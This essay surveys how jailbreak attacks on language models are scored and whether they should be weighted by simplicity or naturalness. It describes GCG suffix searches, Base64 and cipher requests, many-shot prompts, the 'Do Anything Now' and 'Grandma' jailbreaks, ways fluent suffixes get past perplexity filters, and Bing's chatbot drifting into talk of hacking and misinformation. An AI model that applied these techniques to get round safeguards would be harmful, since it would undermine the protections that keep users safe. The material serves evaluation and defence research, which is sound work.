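# Should jailbreaks be weighted by how simple or natural the attacking input is?

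## What is a jailbreak, and why might its wording affect how it is counted?

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce something its safeguards should block. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They process text and generate more of it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, so they also pick up things their developers do not want them to pass on, such as how to make a weapon or break into a computer.

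Researchers test a model's resistance by trying jailbreaks on it and counting the ones that work. Most of these counts weight every success equally, whether it was a plain sentence that anyone might type or a string of gibberish that a search program took hours to find. People disagree about whether the two should count the same.

### Safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. They also use classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) calls refusal training a model-level defence and such classifiers system-level defences.

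An early version of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to protect its model, Claude, checked questions and answers separately. Attackers got round it by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that reads each answer together with the question. A check that takes little compute covers every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a slower, more accurate classifier. Because an over-strict filter also blocks harmless users, the paper reports how much ordinary traffic each system flagged, which was 0.05% for the new one and 0.38% for the old one.

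This layering is usually called defence-in-depth, a term the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) also uses. It matters for the question of wording because an input that gets the model to comply may still trigger a filter, and the filter may react to quite different features of the text.

### How a test works

A jailbreak test needs a set of harmful requests, an attack, a model and a judge. HarmBench, one of the standard tests, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only. The attack turns each request into a new input, for instance by rephrasing it or adding text to it. The model answers, and the judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of requests that got a harmful answer, so 100 out of 400 gives 25%.

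That number means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a threat model by a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests from which the test set is sampled, and the conditions the attacker works under. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and the judge measures success accurately. Published rates often meet neither requirement.

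The choice of judge alone can reverse a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried an attack that translates requests into languages with little text online. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, while a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4 (2.7%). On one of the three models they tested, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help. The number of tries also matters, because an attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has roughly a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries.

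The wording of the attack, by contrast, usually has no effect on the score. In the formal definition in *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), the judge receives the model's answer and the original harmful request, but not the jailbreak. *SoK* sensibly leaves the jailbreak out because an attack can change the surface of a request so much that the judge could no longer tell what the attacker wanted.

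### Readable and gibberish attacks

Some attacks are readable, meaning they are in ordinary language and a person could have written them. The best-known early example is "Do Anything Now", a passage of English that circulated soon after ChatGPT's launch. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, users could add it to almost any forbidden question and get an answer. That made it a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked requests.

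A gibberish attack contains a string with no evident meaning, usually found by a computer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the historical example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix after it. A program swaps tokens in the suffix one at a time, keeps the swap that makes a compliant answer most likely, and repeats the process. Because the program doesn't check whether the suffix reads as language, the result is mostly gibberish.

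Zou and colleagues got Vicuna, a small open model, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. It was more surprising at the time that suffixes they tuned on small open models also worked on commercial models whose internals they could not see. The success rate reached 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude.

Those figures are from 2023, and later ones for the same attack differ. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had a person read every answer and counted 4.2% as successes. Nguyen and colleagues got 18% with their stricter judge. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, got 36%. The three teams used different requests and different judges, so the spread shows little about GCG itself. For the same reason,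 numbers from separate papers are not a sound basis for ranking gibberish attacks against readable ones.

### Why pictures had a rule and text does not

Researchers had already faced the problem of strange inputs with image classifiers, programs that label pictures, and settled on a rule that limits how much the attacker can change the input. The attacker receives a picture x that the classifier labels correctly and adds a change δ, whose size may not exceed a fixed limit ε. For example, each pixel's value may move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attack succeeds if the label changes.

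An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace a cat with a dog, and a classifier that then answers "dog" is correct. The new label is an error only if the picture still shows a cat, and researchers limited changes to a small ε as a convenient proxy for that. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that jailbreaks lack this structure. Working instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever the user typed to get them. The attack has no original input to stay close to, so the definition of the failure sets no limit on what the attacker may type.

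The picture rule made results comparable, and Boreiko and colleagues credit it with much of the progress on robust image classifiers. But it never described real attackers well. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need changes too small to see, and did not find a compelling one. In their best-known example, researchers had worried that someone might alter a stop sign subtly enough to fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues observed that knocking the sign over is far easier. The rule was also a poor measure of visibility, since shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but usually counts as a large change.

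They proposed sorting attackers by the actual limits of their situation. Some must preserve the content of a given item, like a pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter. Others must avoid making a human observer suspicious. A spammer can write anything, as long as the advertisement gets through. Jailbreaking is most like spamming, because the user can type anything that conveys the request in a form the model can act on, usually with nobody watching.

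### Four properties that come apart

If the situation does not supply a limit, researchers can still choose one, but words like "simple" and "natural" tend to blur the differences between the options. An attack may be *short*, *predictable* (each token is about what a reader would expect next, usually measured by perplexity), *possible for a person to write*, or *easy to find*. Familiar kinds of attack have some of these properties without the others.

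| Input | Short | Predictable | Writable by a person | Cheap to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request after dozens of similar example exchanges | no | yes | yes, with some pasting | yes |
| A brief request in a letter-for-letter cipher | yes | no | yes, with pencil and key | yes |
| A brief request in a standard computer encoding | yes | no | hardly, without a converter | yes |
| A suffix from a GCG search | yes | no | no | no |
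| A fluent prompt that an attack program learned to write | varies | yes | yes | no |

The long repetitive prompt shows that length has little to do with effort. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version with twenty example exchanges and no search. By their stricter judge, it succeeded on 22 of 50 requests to Vicuna, 1 of 50 to Qwen3 and none to Llama 2. Vicuna answered 12 of the 50 without any attack. The attack prompt is long, but a few words can describe its pattern, so some researchers prefer description length, the number of bits needed to specify a text, to a character count.

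Encoded requests can look strange and still be easy to make. Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, looks like noise to a person, but anyone can produce it in a second with a free converter. *Jailbroken (2023)* attributes the success of such requests against the models of that time to a difference in training data. The models had learned to read Base64 from their general training text, but the much smaller body of refusal training probably contained nothing so odd. A test that gave less weight to unnatural inputs would have discounted this attack, even though it took no skill.

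All the effort in GCG goes into the search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setting as 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a 20-token suffix. Once someone has found the suffix, anyone else can paste it without repeating the search. Whether the same string counts as an easy attack can therefore depend on whether we measure the effort of finding it or of using it.

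Readable attacks can also take a lot of computing to produce. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and at least some of them were in ordinary English that a person could have typed. A reader couldn't tell from the wording how much computing went into them.

### Does a failure nobody would type matter less?

The case for taking wording into account rests on how people use models. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot wants to know how it will behave with customers, and *Measuring What Matters (2025)*, a guide to testing such applications, recommends prompts that mirror how users would naturally interact with them. The same reasoning applies to people with bad intentions, most of whom will use an easy attack if one exists. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that work on whole prompts through a public chat window as a broad threat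 with a low barrier, because they need no access to the model's internals and less computing for each attempt. On this view, a model that can be jailbroken with one plain sentence is less secure than one that can be jailbroken only with a string of noise that takes a lot of computing to find, and developers lose useful information if a score rates the two equally.

Nasr and colleagues hold the opposite position, which comes from computer security. Attackers will choose whatever input works, so a defence should be judged against the strongest attacker, one who knows how it works and whose computing budget is not artificially small. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads) and designed attacks for each. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The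 new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. If weak attacks can mislead evaluators that badly, a score that discounts odd-looking inputs could mislead them too, since a developer could improve it without defending against those inputs.

This is a good argument against treating a low score on natural inputs as proof of security, but a weaker one for treating gibberish as the worst case, because the strongest attacker may well be a person writing sentences. In the same study, people in a red-teaming competition with over 500 participants succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while gradient-based attacks, the family that includes GCG, were still unreliable.

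Much also depends on whether anything forces an attacker to write naturally. An ordinary chat has no human bystander to force this, but a filter might. Boreiko and colleagues note that some defences reject text with high perplexity, so an attack has to be readable to get past them. Without such a filter, naturalness is at most a rough guide to how many people could come up with an attack unaided, and it is even rougher because people can copy attacks.

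Rando and colleagues suggest that papers should state whether their aim is real security or scientific understanding, because a restricted problem can be useful for the second even when real attackers ignore the restriction. They mention jailbreaks with a fixed length or bounded changes to a sentence as possible examples. The old rule for pictures was a similar restriction, which a robust classifier must meet but which does not make it robust. A limit on simplicity would work the same way for text, because a model must resist short, plain inputs to be secure against anybody, but may still fail on harder ones.

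## How can the simplicity of an attacking input be measured?

Description length measures an input's simplicity better than character count does, because a long prompt may be easy to describe and a short one hard. For example, the only way to describe twenty random characters is usually to list them all. Computer scientists have defined description length exactly, and one attempt to score jailbreaks has already used their definition.

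### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is the language or machine that runs the program p, and |p| is the program's length. A conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. For a jailbreak, y might be the conversation so far, a copy of the target model or a piece of attack software, and K(x | y) depends heavily on this choice.

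The value also depends on U. A program written in one language will run in another if we add an interpreter, so the two values can differ by up to the interpreter's length. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives the example of a Python interpreter written in C++. The interpreter's length does not grow with the string, so theorists who study very long strings can ignore it. But many jailbreaks are only a few hundred bits long, far shorter than an interpreter, so the choice of language can affect the value more than the text does.

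Worse, no program can compute K(x) for every x. We can't run all the short programs to see which output x, because some never stop and there is no general way to tell which. Any program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), and so does any compressed file if we add the length of the decompressor. Lower bounds are much harder to prove for a particular text. A counting argument shows that most texts can't be compressed much: there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand texts of n bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. But the argument doesn't identify those texts, and a string that looks like noise may still be the output of a short program.

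### Scoring a whole conversation

*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024; journal version November 2025) applies these ideas to jailbreaks. It proposes two measures of how much effort a user must put into a conversation to get harmful information out of a model.

*Conversational length* is the total length of the user's messages, excluding the model's replies. For example, if a user asks "What is the capital of France?" (30 characters) and then "What is its population?" (23 characters), the conversational length is 424 bits at eight bits per character.

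*Conversational complexity* replaces the length of each message with its Kolmogorov complexity, given the conversation up to that point:

CC = K(u₁) + K(u₂ | h₁) + … + K(uₙ | hₙ₋₁)

where uᵢ is the user's i-th message and hᵢ is the history through the model's i-th reply. The question about population is cheap under this measure because it follows naturally from an answer about Paris. Burden and colleagues take the user as the reference machine, so that complexity is relative to what the user knows and can do. People do not run programs in the formal sense, so this is an idealisation, and in practice a language model has to stand in for the user.

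The minimum conversational length of an output is the length of the shortest user side of a conversation that produces it, and the minimum conversational complexity is the complexity of the simplest user side that does. Both definitions can apply to an exact text or, more loosely, to any set of answers with some property, such as being harmful. Burden and colleagues worry most about harmful outputs for which both minima are low, because a brief and simple exchange is enough to get them.

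Any successful conversation gives an upper bound on these minima. Proving a lower bound would require ruling out every shorter or simpler conversation. Burden and colleagues say that both minima inherit the incomputability of Kolmogorov complexity. That seems too strong for length, because a chatbot that answers deterministically and has a maximum reply length always stops, so one could in principle try every input in order of length. This is impractical, since five tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 already make about 3 × 10²⁵ possible inputs. Burden and colleagues therefore search collections of recorded conversations, and they admit that the estimated minimum depends heavily on the collection.

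### From probabilities to bits

The estimate of complexity uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. A compression method called arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to encode a text with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

To score a message, the reference model processes the conversation so far and then the message, one token at a time. We take the probability that it gave to each token of the message, convert it to bits and add up the results:

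CC ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ −log₂ p(tᵢⱼ | hᵢ₋₁, tᵢ₁, …, tᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

where tᵢⱼ is the j-th token of the i-th message. If a message has four tokens with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/1,024, it costs 2 + 1 + 3 + 10 = 16 bits. The chatbot's replies affect these probabilities because they are part of the history, but add nothing to the sum themselves. Perplexity comes from the same numbers but averages them over the tokens, so a long, predictable text can have a low perplexity and a high total.

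This estimate leaves out the size of the reference model, which takes up gigabytes and which anyone decoding the message would also need. Leaving it out is defensible if the model stands for knowledge that every user has, such as English. A more serious problem is that the model may miss a pattern. The shortest description of a request in a letter-for-letter cipher may be the plain request plus the rule for shifting letters, but a reference model that doesn't detect the cipher will assign a low probability to almost every letter. The estimate can then be far too high for inputs that look odd but are easy to make.

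Burden and colleagues also say that their main reference model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, may be a poor guide to what people find complex, and that they tested only English, though they got similar results in small pilot tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3.5.

### Three conversations with the same result

Burden and colleagues illustrate the measures by comparing three conversations that all end with a chatbot giving instructions for making a bomb. In the first, the user puts the request inside a long story about a film. In the second, the user sends a short string in some kind of code. In the third, the user claims to be in danger and then makes the request in a plain sentence.

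| Measure | Film story | Coded string | Plain dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw size (bits) | 2,224 | 128 | 504 |
| Compressed with zlib (bits) | 1,480 | 128 | 408 |
| GPT-2 estimate (bits) | 354 | 108 | 103 |
| GPT-3 davinci estimate (bits) | 313 | 115 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B estimate (bits) | 352 | 134 | 115 |
| GPT-2 estimate per character (bits) | 1.3 | 6.8 | 1.6 |

The last row is calculated from the others. The paper's caption gives the raw sizes as bytes, but they are bits, because the user's side of the plain dialogue has 63 characters and 63 × 8 = 504. By the same conversion, the film story has 278 characters and the coded string has 16.

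The film story is the most complex in total but the most predictable per character, because it is long and each token is roughly what a reader would expect. The coded string is the reverse, since it has only 16 characters and nearly all of them are hard to predict. A limit on total complexity would exclude the story first, while a limit on the average per character would exclude the code and allow the story.

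Burden and colleagues consider the plain dialogue the most worrying, because it takes the least effort and could easily come up in ordinary use. They say that a typical user could not easily write or understand the coded string. The totals hardly show this difference. The two inputs are only 5 bits apart under GPT-2 and 19 bits apart under Llama 2. Switching from GPT-2 to Llama 2 raises the dialogue's own score by 12 bits, which is more than the gap between the two inputs under GPT-2.

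Llama 2's estimate for the coded string is 134 bits, more than the 128 bits needed to write it out character by character. Kolmogorov complexity can exceed the raw length only by a small constant, so it makes sense to use whichever description is shorter. The general-purpose compressor zlib shortens the dialogue by only a fifth, because it has no built-in model of English and finds few repetitions in 63 characters. A language model is the better estimator for short, readable text.

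### Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing

Burden and colleagues also scored a real conversation. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, had a long exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney. The exchange began ordinarily, but the chatbot later produced declarations of love and passages about hacking and spreading misinformation.

They used Llama 2 to estimate the complexity of each of Roose's messages, given the conversation before it. The whole conversation was too long for the model, so they limited the history to 2,000 tokens by dropping the oldest turns.

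Roose's early questions, such as "What stresses you out?", scored low. The score jumped when Roose brought up the "shadow self", a term from Jungian psychology for the part of a personality that people hide. It jumped again when Roose asked the chatbot to embrace its shadow self, and again when Roose asked it to imagine destructive acts. After that it stayed fairly high, dropping temporarily when Roose changed the subject or asked the chatbot to go back to searching. Burden and colleagues interpret the peaks as a sign that probing questions take more effort to write.

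That is plausible, but the curve doesn't establish it. A message's score is a sum over its tokens, so long messages tend to score higher, and the quoted probing question is several times as long as the early messages. In the large set of red-teaming conversations they also analysed, length and complexity had a correlation of 0.95. The score also rose around the chatbot's declarations of love, perhaps because the conversation had become so strange that Roose's messages were harder to predict.

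The analysis doesn't show how hard it was to get such output from Bing, either. One conversation gives an upper bound on the minimum effort needed, and Roose was not looking for the simplest route. Burden and colleagues contrast this exchange with the early "Grandma" jailbreak, in which users got forbidden material by presenting the request as innocent help for a grandmother.

### A random-looking string with a short recipe

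Gibberish attacks generated by a program are the hardest problem for any measure based on description length. A suffix found by a search such as GCG has a very short description for anyone who has the program. The estimate below is a new, unpublished calculation.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, so writing out a 20-token suffix takes about 340 bits. That vocabulary size is realistic, since *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of about 30,000 to 150,000 tokens for current vocabularies.

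Suppose the attacker has the target model, the search program and the harmful request. The search makes random choices, but a computer derives them from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed reproduces the same run. A seed might take 32 bits, so the complexity of the suffix given the attacker's tools is at most about 32 bits plus a small constant. That is less than a third of GPT-2's score for the plain dialogue, so a measure meant to mark gibberish attacks as complicated rates this one as simpler than three short sentences of English.

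An obvious reply is that the 32 bits hide an enormous amount of computing. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that takes running time into account. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates it with the remark that a very short program is not very practical if it runs for a million years before giving an answer. Levin's complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program and takes the minimum over all programs:

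Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U outputs x from p in t steps }

The logarithm makes sense if we imagine someone looking for x by trying programs blindly. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the running time also doubles the work, so both should raise the measure by the same amount. Levin's measure is also computable, although computing it exactly would take far too long. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) notes that Kt(x) is never more than the length of x plus the logarithm of that length and a constant, because a program can contain x and print it. We can therefore stop any program once its running time alone puts it above this bound.

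Ehghaghi and colleagues report that a GCG search against the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reached a 50% success rate after an average of 503.6 trillion arithmetic operations per request. This running time contributes log₂(5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 49 bits. Adding 32 bits for the seed gives a total of 81 bits.

Their search was short, however. It started from 20 exclamation marks and ran for at most ten rounds of 128 candidates each. Each round replaced at most one token, so at least half of the exclamation marks remained, and the final suffix would take fewer than 340 bits to write out. The standard search that Nasr and colleagues describe makes 256,000 queries, about 200 times as many. This adds roughly 8 bits and brings the total to 89, about a quarter of 340. Closing the gap would take a search of about 2³⁰⁸ operations, which no computer could ever perform.

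This count of operations is rough because an arithmetic operation is not a step of Levin's machine, but a thousandfold error would change the total by only 10 bits. The comparison with the plain dialogue is even rougher, because the dialogue's 103 bits leave out the billions of operations needed to decode it with GPT-2. Levin's measure would add the logarithm of that number.

We could avoid this result in several ways, but each changes what we are measuring. We could count the search program as part of the description. Even one kilobyte of code takes about 8,000 bits, so writing out the suffix would then be shorter. Counting the program makes sense for an attacker who would have to invent the method, but not for one who can download it. We could also multiply the logarithm of the time by some weight. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* describes a continuum of such combinations, and in this example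 a weight of about 5.4 would raise the total to 340. But the theory gives no reason to choose that weight, and if computing is the real obstacle, it is simpler to report the amount of computation directly.

Alternatively, we could score the text with a reference model that has no access to the attacker's tools, as Burden and colleagues do in practice. A GCG suffix will then usually score as complex. This is a reasonable measure of how unlikely an ordinary user is to type the suffix, but not of how hard it is to obtain for someone with the right software.

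### How long does a jailbreak need to be?

The measures so far depend on the input alone. Separate theoretical work is about how much input it takes to overcome a model's training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour the model has some chance of showing.

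They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved source, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Safety training makes α small but not zero. A prompt then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule, so each sentence that is more likely under P₋ than under P₊ raises the weight of P₋ in what the model writes next.

Suppose that a sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds by at least β on average. The bad source starts at a disadvantage of about log(1/α), so it should take about log(1/α)/β sentences to overcome it. The theorem adds a margin. To get within ε of the bad source's behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to +1, a prompt of this many sentences suffices:

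(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The logarithms here are natural. Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. Making bad behaviour rarer increases this length only slightly, since reducing α by a factor of a million adds fewer than three sentences even when β is only 5.

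Other precautions lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't make an attack impossible. Placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text increases the required length in proportion to the length of the instruction. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β to the required length. An attacker also needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt, because each well-behaved reply becomes evidence for P₊.

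To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to show the opposite of a desired behaviour. They then fed sentences from the copy to the original. The original came to resemble the copy after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The bad source must stay bad whatever the prompt, and must stay distinguishable from the good one as the text grows, although Wolf and colleagues show that the second condition can be relaxed somewhat. Their experiments used retrained copies in place of the actual sources, which nobody can extract from a model. They mainly tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which differ considerably from detailed help with a weapon. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that stops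 the answer. The length it gives is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so a cleverly chosen string could be much shorter.

The mixture does imply another kind of minimum, though, on how surprising a successful prompt must be. If a prompt s makes the bad source at least as likely as the good one, then by Bayes' rule αP₋(s) is at least half of P(s). Since P₋(s) cannot exceed 1, P(s) is at most 2α. So if the model itself is the reference model, s has a description length of at least log₂(1/α) − 1 bits. With Wolf and colleagues' values for α, this is between 25 and 42 bits. In this theory, making bad behaviour rarer raises the minimum for every successful prompt, which is a reason to take description length seriously. But the minimum is low, since even the short plain dialogue came to 103 bits under GPT-2.

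Later work has tested the same idea on prompts filled with examples. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, suppressed a behaviour through training, then tried to bring it back by adding examples of it to the prompt. A formula based on Bayes' rule accurately predicted when this would work. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, objected that earlier mixture theories, including that of Wolf and colleagues, had little direct support from the behaviour of real models. They looked at the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, as it responded to different sets of examples. Two clusters fit these states better than one, three or four, on a standard score that penalises extra parameters. This is consistent with a mixture of two sources, but the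 clusters might partly reflect differences between the prompts the researchers supplied.

In these theories, length matters only as a stand-in for the amount of evidence. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives less weight to examples that resemble one another, because they repeat the same evidence. Description length treats repetition in roughly the same way.

How well length measures an attack's difficulty also depends on the model's training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five open models to refuse requests with GCG suffixes attached. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. They argue that to defend against suffixes of length M, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length grows with the square root of M. Their proof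 is for a much simpler network that performs linear regression, so the experiments are better evidence about language models.

Very short inputs can also have large effects. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for strings of up to ten tokens that would make a model produce a chosen next token after a passage from Wikipedia. They succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was among the 75 most likely tokens. With four tokens or fewer, they could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. One token is not a harmful answer, but the result suggests we shouldn't assume an output is out of reach because the model gives it a tiny probability. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, accounted for longer outputs by proposing to measure how many input bits an attacker must control to determine one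 bit of output.

### What a short prompt reveals about the model

The length of the shortest successful prompt can also show where the information in an answer came from. An attacker could type out a complete set of instructions and ask the model to repeat them. The answer might count as harmful even though the model contributed nothing. But if a few words produce several pages, most of the content must have come from the model.

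*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng et al., 2024) uses this reasoning to test whether a model has memorised a text. Its adversarial compression ratio divides the number of tokens in the text by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model output the text exactly. A text from the training data counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. The length of the shortest prompt resembles the text's Kolmogorov complexity, with the language model as the machine and the prompt as the program. Minimum conversational length has the same structure, except that the target can be any harmful answer rather than one exact text.

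The search for the shortest prompt starts by running GCG on a string of five tokens. If GCG finds a prompt that works, the search repeats with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. This gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one. Random search, used in place of GCG as a check, found slightly longer prompts but the same overall pattern.

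They tried the method on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. The 1.4-billion-parameter version had memorised nearly half of a set of famous quotations and some sentences from Wikipedia. GCG could also make a model output random strings of tokens, or sentences from news articles published after the models' training, but only with prompts at least as long as the texts.

One of their experiments comes close to a jailbreak. They instructed the chat version of Llama 2 not to provide famous quotations, and it refused an ordinary request for one. When they added a short optimised string, it produced the quotation anyway. Although the instruction had blocked the ordinary request, it hardly lengthened the shortest prompt that produced the quotation.

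A high ratio does not always mean that the model has memorised the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a very short prompt asking a model to count from 1 to 1,000 also produces a very long answer, because the model can work the answer out. This exception is awkward for copyright but matters less for jailbreaks, since instructions that a model works out for itself can be as dangerous as instructions that it has memorised.

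## How can the naturalness of an attacking input be measured?

When researchers call a jailbreak natural, they usually mean that it has low perplexity. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) treats perplexity as a measure of how readable and fluent a jailbreak is. Perplexity uses the same token probabilities as the estimate of conversational complexity, but averages them over the text.

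### Perplexity

For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the reference model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying the n values of 1/p and taking the nth root gives the same result. For example, if a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50, the product of 2, 10 and 50 is 1,000, and the perplexity is its cube root, 10. This means that, on average, the text was as hard for the model to predict as if each token had been picked at random from ten equally likely ones.

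Because perplexity is averaged over the whole text, it can stay low even when a long stretch of prose contains a short stretch of nonsense. If 180 tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 37. Some researchers therefore also score short windows of the text separately.

In short texts, a single odd token can dominate a text's perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity for three sentences about a film. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and "This film is bad", which means the opposite, has 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the first sentence's perplexity to 1,045, though any reader would still understand it. The paper warns against using perplexity to judge whether people would notice a change to a text.

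### A filter against gibberish

Jailbreak researchers first used perplexity as a defence, soon after GCG appeared in 2023. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to score 1,407 prompts from a GCG search. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The rest were all above 200, except those that still ended in the row of exclamation marks that the search starts from.

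Alon and Kamfonas compared the attacks with large collections of everyday questions and instructions, and found that some of these had ten times the attacks' perplexity. These were mostly single words or short phrases containing code, mathematics, odd symbols, misspellings or words from other languages. GCG prompts are longer because they contain a complete request and a suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in their test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

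That gap has not closed. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tried 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources on six open models behind a perplexity filter. The filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials across five thresholds, although 346 of those trials ended in a successful jailbreak. But perplexity still works very well for detecting the kind of text it was first used on. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a model with only a billion parameters could separate real users' queries almost perfectly from strings made by a GCG-based method.

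Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured perplexity with the model under attack. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. They applied this threshold to whole prompts and a separate one to chunks of ten tokens. Across five open models, the whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of GCG attacks and the chunk filter missed none.

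On average, the two filters also flagged 6.3% and 8.9% of ordinary instructions. The rate depended heavily on the reference model. The chunk filter flagged 2.5% of the instructions with ChatGLM and 16.2% of the same instructions with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues thought that refusing so many harmless prompts would be unacceptable, but that a service could send flagged prompts for further checks.

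They also changed GCG's search to favour suffixes with low perplexity. The new suffixes could nearly always pass the whole-prompt filter, but only about one in five passed the chunk filter, and putting more weight on perplexity made the attack useless. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weak search methods available at the time, and attackers have since found better ones. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that fluent suffixes can now match the whole-prompt perplexity of ordinary text. Short windows may still contain spikes, but an isolated spike is poor evidence of an attack, so their detector looks for a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token.

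### From a filter to a threat model

Boreiko and colleagues use a perplexity test to compare attacks fairly. In their threat model, a jailbreak counts only if its perplexity is below a fixed threshold. They also compare attacks by how much computing each one uses.

A perplexity threshold means nothing without a reference model. The 2024 survey notes that attack papers typically compute perplexity with the target model, while defence papers more often use one separate model throughout. *One Leak Away* (2025), an attack paper, calls prompts natural if their perplexity is below 150, and uses this test in place of human judgements. Alon and Kamfonas found that the best single threshold for GPT-2 was about 1,000, but we can't judge how strict either threshold is by comparing the two numbers.

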